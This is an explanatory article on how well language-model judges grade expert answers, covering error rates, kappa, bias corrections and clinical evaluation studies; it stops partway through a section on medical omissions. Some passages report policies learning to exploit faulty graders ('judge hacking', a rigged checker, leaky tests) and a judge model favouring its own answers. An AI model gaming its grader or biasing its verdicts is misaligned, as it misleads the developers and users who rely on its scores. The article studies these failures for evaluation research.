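# How reliable language-model judges are on expert work and on problems they cannot solve

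## Language-model judges and where their grades are used

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades answers written by others, usually other language models. Developers and researchers now use judges to grade exam answers, medical advice, legal drafts, mathematical proofs and computer code, because a judge can grade thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for people who compare chatbots (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this the dominant way of grading in the field.

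The 2023 result concerned which of two chat replies people preferred. Expert work is different because an answer can please every lay reader and still be wrong.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

A judge always receives a question, a candidate answer and an instruction on how to grade. It may also receive a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, or a reference answer to compare against, ideally one that an expert has checked. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, put the arrangement into one line:

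(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type of grading, criteria, answer, optional reference)

A language-model judge may return a result (a score, a label or a choice), an explanation of that result, and feedback suggesting improvements, though many set-ups ask only for the result. The judge generates all of these as ordinary text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines judging simply as generating text from a prompt that contains the answer being judged. The prompt can be very short. One template it reproduces supplies an article and a sentence, asks whether the article supports the sentence, and allows only "Yes" or "No" in reply.

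Zheng and colleagues give a fuller example, in which a user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's purchase of bonds affects daily life. The first model gives three nearly identical lines about the money supply. The second writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, given the question and both answers, called the first repetitive and the second "relevant and accurate", and preferred the second. The preference is sensible, but the second answer contains an error. It says bond purchases push mortgage rates up, when in standard economics they push rates down. GPT-4 missed this, as would a reader who knows no economics.

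### Ways of grading

That example is pairwise grading, in which the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single grading, the judge gives one answer a score or simply accepts or rejects it. Pairwise grading works well for small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing ten models on one question takes 45 pairings, while single grading takes only ten grades. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores shift more when the judge model changes. The two methods can also contradict each other. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when comparing them directly. For expert work, the bigger limitation of pairwise grading is that the better of two answers may still be wrong.

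Judges of both kinds tend to favour longer answers, and pairwise judges often favour whichever answer comes first.

Whether the judge has a reference answer matters more. A reference-free judge works from only the question and the candidate answer, which Li and colleagues consider weak wherever the model lacks the relevant knowledge. With a reference, the judge decides whether two answers match instead of whether one is right. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 two answers to each in both orders, for twenty trials. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 trials with the default prompt and in 3 with a reference in the prompt. Ten questions is a very small sample and GPT-4 is an old model, but the size of the drop explains why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends a reference for facts the judge may not reliably know. Any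 error in the reference then carries over into the judge's grading. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty graders, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding test, are wrong.

### Measuring models and training them

The older use of a judge's grades is to measure how well a model performs. A developer runs the model on a fixed set of questions, the judge grades the answers, and the average grade becomes the model's score.

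The newer use is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. A grader gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make answers like the well-rewarded ones more likely. One grader can serve both purposes. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a judge that scored answers to 402 prompts, each with a rubric of about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had selected. When the judge provided the reward for 50 training steps, the policy's mean rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The judge cost about $12 in total, less than an hour of most experts' time. A further comparison with a different judge pointed the same way but was inconclusive.

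Developers usually prefer a mechanical check where one exists. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run submitted code against tests, and the result serves as a "verifiable reward". *RubricHub* (2026) points out that such checks need a clear ground truth. Much professional work has none in a form that a program can read. Comparing strings cannot establish whether a treatment plan is safe or a contract clause protects the client. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do badly on open-ended questions for the same reason. For such work, the remaining options are human graders, who are slow and expensive, and language-model judges.

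A rubric limits the judge's discretion but doesn't remove it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes that judges usually just read the response, so they may struggle to verify even a mechanical constraint that the rubric states correctly. In the experiments in *Judging the Judges*, training with a different judge but the same rubric produced a meaningfully different policy.

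### Two kinds of error

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference. Suppose experts have already marked 100 answers, and a judge then grades them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 12 of 40, or 30%. The judge agrees with the experts on 82 of the 100 answers. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. The figure also means little unless we know how often two experts agree with each other.

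Now give the same judge a harder set, on which only 10 of 100 answers are right. At the same rates it accepts 9 of the right answers and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. The model's reported score is 36%, its true score is 10%, and three out of four accepted answers are wrong. The judge has not changed at all. The general relation is

share accepted = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × share right

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Anyone who knows both rates can run the formula backwards and recover the true 10% from the reported 36%. The correction fails if the judge's rates themselves shift as the questions get harder, which is a large part of what anyone relying on a judge for expert work has to find out.

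Mechanical checkers tend to err by rejecting right answers, and language-model judges by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, an error that typically comes from unexpected notation. A language-model judge on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The pattern has exceptions, including one reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

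### Why a false positive costs more in training

A false positive changes the model when a judge's grades are used for training. When the grades are used only for measurement, it adds one wrong mark to an average but leaves the answers unchanged, and a later audit can correct the score.

The mechanism is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, and the procedure turns each reward into an "advantage":

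advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest become less likely. If the policy gives eight wrong answers to a question it cannot yet solve and the judge accepts one, the mean reward is 1/8, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. Training on that question then makes the policy write more answers like the accepted wrong one. If the judge rejects the only right answer among eight, along with the seven wrong ones, every reward and advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This is the most common effect of a false negative on hard questions, but a false negative can also do direct harm. If the judge accepts another answer in the group, training makes the right one less likely.

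Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over a whole training run if the errors fall at random. The direction depends only on J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Writing p for the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, η for the learning rate and σ(p) for the standard deviation of the rewards, they derive

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

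When J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows their decline. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is below zero, wrong answers take over. The judge in the table has a J of 0.6, so on this account a policy should still learn from it, but more slowly. Experiments on Python programming reproduced the turning point at zero. In those experiments, the final score also depended on the type of error, which the formula leaves out. At a J of 0.3, a reward whose errors were mostly false negatives gave a final score of 16.0, and one whose errors were mostly false positives gave 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

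Real graders rarely err at random, so the reassuring part of the theory mostly does not apply to them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it on every attempt, so the error does not average out over training. Gupta and Joshi recount an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who rigged the checker of an arithmetic task to accept any answer containing the word "python". The policy's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the rigged rule fired only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A persistent flaw does not always do damage, however. In another case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by more than eight points while accuracy on fresh problems hardly changed. False positives are dangerous when the policy can learn to produce them at will. Such errors lead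 to judge hacking, in which training raises the judge's acceptance rate without a matching rise in correctness.

### Two intuitions about checking and solving

Whether a judge can be good enough for expert work depends partly on how hard it is to check an answer compared with finding one, a long-standing question on which two intuitions conflict.

One view is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A Sudoku, for example, takes a while to fill in but moments to verify. The AI researcher Wei uses such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* to forecast that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation" across sports, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. His best figures come from a machine-learning conference,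 where writing a paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance 77% of the time. Because the conference rejects most submissions, two committees would agree fairly often by chance. People also recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it, a psychological version of the claim that *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces to research on memory. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that finding an answer means searching a vast space and checking one does not.

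For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions to frontier mathematics problems, and the models then graded their own steps. Each model graded a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a grader that accepted every step would agree with the annotators on the share of steps that were right, so only the margin above that share counts as skill at checking.

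The opposing intuition is that people cannot grade what they cannot do. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that doing well in a field often takes the same skills as evaluating performance in it. They gave 84 students a grammar test, and some weeks later asked the weakest and strongest quarters to grade five classmates' papers. The strong students' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66, and the weak students' at 0.37. A second experiment came closer to showing that skill improves judgement. Among the weakest students on a logic test, those who then received a short training packet correctly judged whether their own answers were right or wrong for an average of 9.3 out of ten, against 3.5 for those who did not. Still, 0.37 is well above zero, and grammar favours the argument because marking a multiple-choice item without a key means answering it.

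Whether grading an answer is easier than producing one depends a good deal on the type of task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that when a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can grade it, by solving it once and comparing. Someone who can only grade answers may have to test candidates for a very long time to find the right one. When a question has many right answers, producing a safe one can be easier than judging an arbitrary submission. Wei concedes that some tasks are harder to check than to do, such as an essay whose claims take longer to check than they took to write. Leike cautions that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that rewriting a piece of code may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it without running it. Leike also cites the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but it offers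 less support than it seems to, because it concerns problems whose solutions are by definition quick to check, which is not guaranteed for work such as a legal opinion.

For judges, this disagreement can be tested using solve accuracy, the share of problems that a judge answers correctly when it has to solve them itself. If checking is easier than solving, a judge's grades should remain reliable on problems where its solve accuracy is low, but if grading requires the ability to do the work, its false positive rate should rise as solve accuracy falls. An early observation by Zheng and colleagues fits neither view well. They found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary mathematics problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was grading misled it.

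## How to test a judge against experts

Testing a judge means having experts grade some of the same answers and comparing the two sets of grades. The tester first samples answers from the models the judge will grade in practice, and makes sure the sample includes enough hard questions. Several experts then grade the answers without seeing one another's grades or the judge's. The tester measures how much the experts agree with one another before comparing the judge with them.

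### Choosing the answers

The test should use answers from the models that the judge will grade in practice, because a judge can be much better at grading one model than another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's, which is hard to tell from guessing.

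A judge's reliability also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question in each set. In the easy set, the six came from models of very different strength, and in the hard set, all six came from one capable model. Judges contradicted themselves about three times as often on the hard set, for instance by changing their preference when two answers swapped places. Reinforcement learning resembles the hard set because the judge has to tell apart several answers from the same policy. A judge that reliably separates a strong model from a weak one may therefore still be a poor source of rewards.

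The sample also needs enough wrong answers. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because most of the feedback was valid.

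Adding hard cases on purpose solves this problem, but it can also change the judge's overall score. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsupported claims that it catches, was 0.67 on 550 responses weighted towards difficult cases and 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288. Crayton's reference labels came from another language model, so these figures don't measure agreement with experts, but they show how much the choice of sample can affect a score. A sensible design uses a random sample to estimate the overall error rates and a separate set of hard cases to find failures. Recording which questions the judge can solve itself is also useful, since its errors may be concentrated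 among the others.

### Getting grades from the experts

Experts should grade independently, because people who see another grade tend to move their own towards it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users dispute an answer, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. If the experts had seen the judge's labels, the trial would have partly measured how much the judge influenced them. Hiding which model wrote each answer and shuffling the order remove two further sources of bias.

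The experts and the judge also need the same instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers have used SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later researchers gave their judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and used scales as short as 1 to 3 and as long as 1 to 100. If the judge's scores then correlate with the human ones, it is unclear what the two have in common. The paper also distinguishes reliability (getting the same result again) from validity (measuring the intended thing). Agreement among experts is evidence only of reliability, because three experts who all reward a confident tone will agree closely without measuring correctness.

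The tester then has to turn several grades into one standard. Testers usually use the majority grade, but individual experts do not always match it either, so a judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how an expert would score against the same standard. A more lenient standard counts the judge as right if it matches any of the experts. With pass/fail grades, the judge can then be wrong only where the experts are unanimous. If each of three experts independently has a 70% chance of giving the better-supported grade, they will split on 63% of the answers, and either verdict will count as right on those. The lenient standard therefore makes sense only where more than one grade is defensible. The result also depends on who counts as an expert, especially in medicine.

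Correlation does not show whether a judge gives the same scores as the experts, because a judge that gives every answer two points more than they do still correlates with them perfectly. For *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exam questions, three legal experts each scored the same 50 answers blind. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, but their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that also penalises differences in level, was only 0.49. Pass/fail grades do not distinguish a near miss from nonsense, but they match the decision that a user of the answer has to make, and they are needed to calculate the true and false positive rates. If the experts give scores, the tester should fix the pass mark before looking at the judge's results.

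A judge can rank models correctly while grading single answers badly. If its error rates are the same for two models, the gap it reports between them is the true gap multiplied by J, so with enough answers it ranks them correctly whenever J is above zero. That may be enough to choose between two models, but someone relying on a particular answer needs the verdict on that answer to be right.

### Cohen's kappa

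Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. It is a flattering figure when most of the answers are right, since a judge can then agree with the experts by accepting nearly everything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the two graders would reach if each accepted the same share of answers as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose experts find that 80 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all 80 along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones:

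| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 85 answers, which is 85%. The judge accepts 95% of the answers and the experts accept 80%, so by chance both would accept 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% and both would reject 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 77%, and

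κ = (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.35

The judge accepted 15 of the 20 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 75%. Accepting every answer would have given 80% agreement and a kappa of zero, so this judge's only advantage over that is the five wrong answers it caught. The judge in the previous section's table agreed with the experts slightly less often but caught far more of the wrong answers, and its kappa was about 0.62.

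Kappa changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. On a set where only 10% of the answers were right, the earlier judge's error rates stayed the same, but its kappa would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.28. Kappas from different samples are therefore not directly comparable, and a trial should also report both error rates.

### How far the experts agree with each other

Whether a judge's kappa is good enough depends on how well experts agree with each other, which varies greatly between tasks. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52 on the question of what became of the disputed claim, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. The modest agreement was probably due mostly to the difficulty of the labelling task, so replacing the judge with another expert would have gained little.

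In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI to compare ten pairs of research reports written by an AI system. Five people judged each pair. The language-model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

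The judge's 68% agreement with individual experts on which of two reports is better is a good result, given that the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time and guessing would score 50%. If each expert has a 70% chance of picking the generally preferred report, two experts will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picked the preferred report would then match an individual expert only 70% of the time, so 68% is close to the best score available.

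But the experts' 58% agreement with each other also makes them a weaker standard. If each report in a pair is equally likely to win, 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.16, so these experts barely shared a view of which report was better. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks expert consensus more closely than a typical individual expert does. I would state this more weakly if the judge had not matched the majority on eight pairs, and even that result is based on only ten pairs.

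*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes one of two statistical tests for deciding whether a judge can replace human graders. It requires at least three human graders and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one grader at a time and checks whether the judge's grades or the missing grader's are closer to those of the remaining graders. The judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the graders, after an allowance for its lower cost. In *LEXam*, a panel of language-model judges passed this test against three legal experts, even without the allowance.

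The original test needs the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical with busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's grade and recalculates the agreement, repeating this over many random resamples of the items. By default, the judge passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than about 10%, with allowance for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and 95 with the best prompt for each judge.

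Omar and colleagues advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2 on a kappa-like scale, because there is then too little agreement for a judge to preserve. Agreement in the research-report comparison would probably be below that threshold. Passing shows only that the judge agrees with people about as well as a typical grader does. The test sets no limit on the false positive rate, and a judge that repeats the experts' mistakes passes more easily.

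### Recovering the true pass rate

Once a trial has measured the judge's error rates, the tester can apply the previous section's relation in reverse to answers that no expert has seen:

share right = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge in the worked example has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.75. If it accepts 95% of a new batch, the estimate is

(0.95 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.80

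This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to judges and adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the error rates and the new batch.

That uncertainty can be large. The 75% in the example comes from only 20 wrong answers, and its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 89%. As that rate rises from 53% to 89%, the estimated share of right answers falls from 89% to about 55%, with the judge still accepting 95% of all answers. Dividing by J, which is only 0.25 here, magnifies every error in the inputs. Suppose a better judge, with the 90% and 30% rates from the previous section's table, is tested on 100 right and 100 wrong expert-graded answers. If it then accepts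 half of a very large batch, the interval for the share of right answers is still about 21 points wide.

Sometimes it is better to leave the judge out. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with using the same number of expert grades on a random sample and reporting their average. For a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction can do better only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot replies, was accurate enough for the correction to do better, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

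### When the judge's error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new answers as in the trial, but the share of right answers can differ. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of right answers in the trial sample from 30% to 70%, and the corrected estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average. The paper's own calibration method drifted by up to 14 points.

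A change in the error rates themselves does much more harm. Suppose the new batch is harder, so that the judge in the worked example now accepts 90% of wrong answers, and only 40% of the batch is right. The judge will then accept 94% of all the answers. Using the old error rates, we would estimate that (0.94 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 76% of the batch is right, which is nearly double the true share, and we could not detect the mistake from the judge's grades.

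A judge's grades can rank two models in the wrong order. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it stretched from −64 to +53 points.

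Fiedler gets better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = expert pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's acceptance on the full batch − judge's acceptance on the sample)

The expert sample must consist of answers from the model under test. The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge barely changes the experts' average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true lead of 4.8. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, PPI++ goes wrong when the share of right answers in the expert sample differs from that in the batch. Drawing the expert sample at random from the batch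 protects both methods.

Another approach lets the error rates vary within the batch. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the answers by a feature that affects the judge, such as length, then correcting each group separately and averaging. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, group answers by the judge's own confidence. They estimate the pass rate and both error rates together, and use the expert-graded answers to keep the error rates within a plausible range, which matters most when expert grades are scarce. Compared with the strongest alternative, their method cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% with groups and at most about 9% without them. But each group needs its own expert grades, and grouping by confidence helps only if confidence tracks the judge's mistakes.

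AICET instead used expert labels on feedback from five different models to estimate each judge's biases. This cut the largest error in any model's estimated score to 1.2 points, from 14.8 with a majority vote of the 14 judges. The labelling took about 200 hours of human work. None of these methods can detect a change that the expert sample does not contain, so a new model or a harder set of questions requires new expert grades.

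### Errors in the expert standard

All of these calculations assume that the experts' grades are correct, which becomes less safe as models improve. Suppose 5% of an answer key is wrong. If a model gets half the questions right, only about 5% of its apparent mistakes are actually correct answers. If it gets 98% right, about 71% of them are.

Expert solutions can contain errors, as Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations that specialists in theoretical physics had supplied with solutions. They graded by comparing numerical answers because they considered a language-model judge an extra source of error. At first they marked Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every such case the corrected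 solution agreed with the model's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists re-examined six benchmarks. The physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference answers or graders that marked right answers wrong. Some of the corrected scores should be read with care, because the physicists often dropped flawed questions instead of repairing them. The clearest comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, where they kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and used the same grader throughout. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

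Errors in the standard also distort a judge's measured error rates. If 5 of the 15 apparent false positives in the worked example were right answers, the judge's false positive rate would be 10 out of 15 wrong answers, or 67%, instead of 75%. Errors can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge given a faulty reference answer will tend to reject right answers just as the experts did, and each of these rejections will count as a success.

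Experts should recheck the answers on which they and the judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from the judge. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which everyone agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the judge's score but never lower it, and it misses any mistakes that the judge and the experts share.

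## Agreement with clinicians on medical answers

Researchers have compared judges with clinicians on tasks ranging from checking hospital notes to assessing advice for patients, and two scoping reviews from 2026 summarize the results. A scoping review maps the research on a topic, usually without pooling it into one estimate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies, all but seven of them published since the start of 2025. Across 13 of these studies, raw agreement between judges and human experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

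Much of the spread seems to come from differences between the tasks. A panel of four models reached 0.96 when scoring multiple-choice questions written from clinical guidelines. A judge that checked 13,290 separate statements in accounts of hospital stays reached 0.89. On mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective, the figure was 0.73. The lowest figure, 0.66, came from GPT-5.2, which had the narrow but fiddly task of deciding whether the link between a biomedical term and a database entry was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

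*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies and finds a similar decline. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured assessments and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex clinical reasoning. These ranges mix different measures, since the 0.47 is a correlation between raters and the 0.71 is an F1 score. The review also gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning, so I would trust the direction of the decline more than its size.

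The evidence behind both reviews is also thin. Of the 49 studies, 13 involved no human experts in validation, and the other 36 involved a median of three.

### How the choice of expert standard changes the result

One of the 13 agreement figures depends almost entirely on what counts as the experts' answer. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) had GPT-4 compare 246 pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and online consultations. Llama 2 wrote one summary in each pair and GPT-3.5 wrote the other, and GPT-4 could prefer either or call a tie. Four medical experts graded the same pairs. Two people without medical training graded the pairs from the three simpler datasets and agreed on a joint verdict.

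| Standard | GPT-4's agreement with it |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four experts | 83% |
| The expert panel's majority verdict | 51% |
| The single expert it matched most often | 51% |
| The single expert it matched least often | 37% |
| The two non-experts (three datasets) | 64% |

The 83% is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge that guessed at random would have scored at least 60%. All four experts agreed on only 19% of the pairs, and on the rest, at least two of the three possible verdicts counted as right.

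The panel's verdict was a tie on about 49% of the pairs, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have agreed with the panel almost as often as GPT-4 did, at 51%. GPT-4 did not call every pair a tie, and its kappa with the panel, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at roughly 0.24. The experts' average kappa with one another was between 0.04 and 0.24, depending on the dataset. GPT-4 therefore agreed with the panel about as well as the experts agreed with one another on the dataset where they agreed most, but the experts hardly shared a standard for it to meet.

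GPT-4 matched none of the experts on 42 of the 246 pairs of summaries. It called 35 of these a tie, and in the other seven it chose a summary that no expert had preferred, often because it overlooked a subtle clinical difference.

On the three simpler datasets, GPT-4 agreed with non-experts on 64% of pairs and with experts on 51%, while the experts and non-experts agreed with each other on only 38%. The confidence intervals for GPT-4's two figures overlap, so the evidence that it agrees more with non-experts is tentative. Still, the result is worrying for developers who save money by validating a judge only against non-experts, because here they would have reported noticeably higher agreement than if they had used experts.

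### Specialists grading answers to real clinical questions

Medical expertise is also divided by specialty, but most evaluations ask a few doctors to grade answers from many fields. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead matched 149 practising US physicians to questions in their own specialties. The 620 questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. Each physician compared pairs of anonymous answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three leading general models of the time, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three general models then judged the same pairs of anonymous answers.

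The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five dimensions, and the judges generally agreed that it was best. They agreed much less about the other systems. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Gemini averaged 0.467 across the five dimensions, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. The four systems form six pairs per dimension, or 30 in total. Gemini put 22 of these in the physicians' order, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12.

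Combining the three judges into a panel did not help. The panel scored −0.067, which means it agreed with the physicians on 14 of the 30 pairs, worse than Gemini or Claude alone. Putting OpenEvidence first on every dimension would alone have matched the physicians on 15 pairs, so the panel must have disagreed with them about the best system on at least one dimension.

Some of these mismatches mean little. On accuracy, the physicians' margin of wins over losses was −1.5 points for Claude and −2.1 for Gemini, so their order could easily have been reversed. The mismatch over GPT-5.5 matters more, because the physicians ranked it last on all five dimensions, by a wide margin on accuracy, yet as a judge it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. The judges worked from a short prompt with minimal reasoning, and might have done better with a more careful set-up.

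Physicians and judges agreed most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer, so some of that agreement may reflect only a shared liking for length.

The physicians' judgments used as the standard here have their own weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, about half of whom had accounts with it, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the evaluation. The researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They contrast their result with an earlier study in which general models outperformed specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. That study used 12 physicians from one institution, who scored each answer separately against a rubric, and its questions came from a hospital-style enterprise version of ChatGPT rather than from OpenEvidence. A language-model judge could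 therefore pass a test of agreement with one of these groups of doctors and fail with the other.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Patients can sometimes notice a false statement in an answer, but they cannot see what it leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick out answers with omissions that might harm a patient. The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training. The prompts ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. The clearest test used MedExpert, a set of 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked each omission and how much harm it could do.

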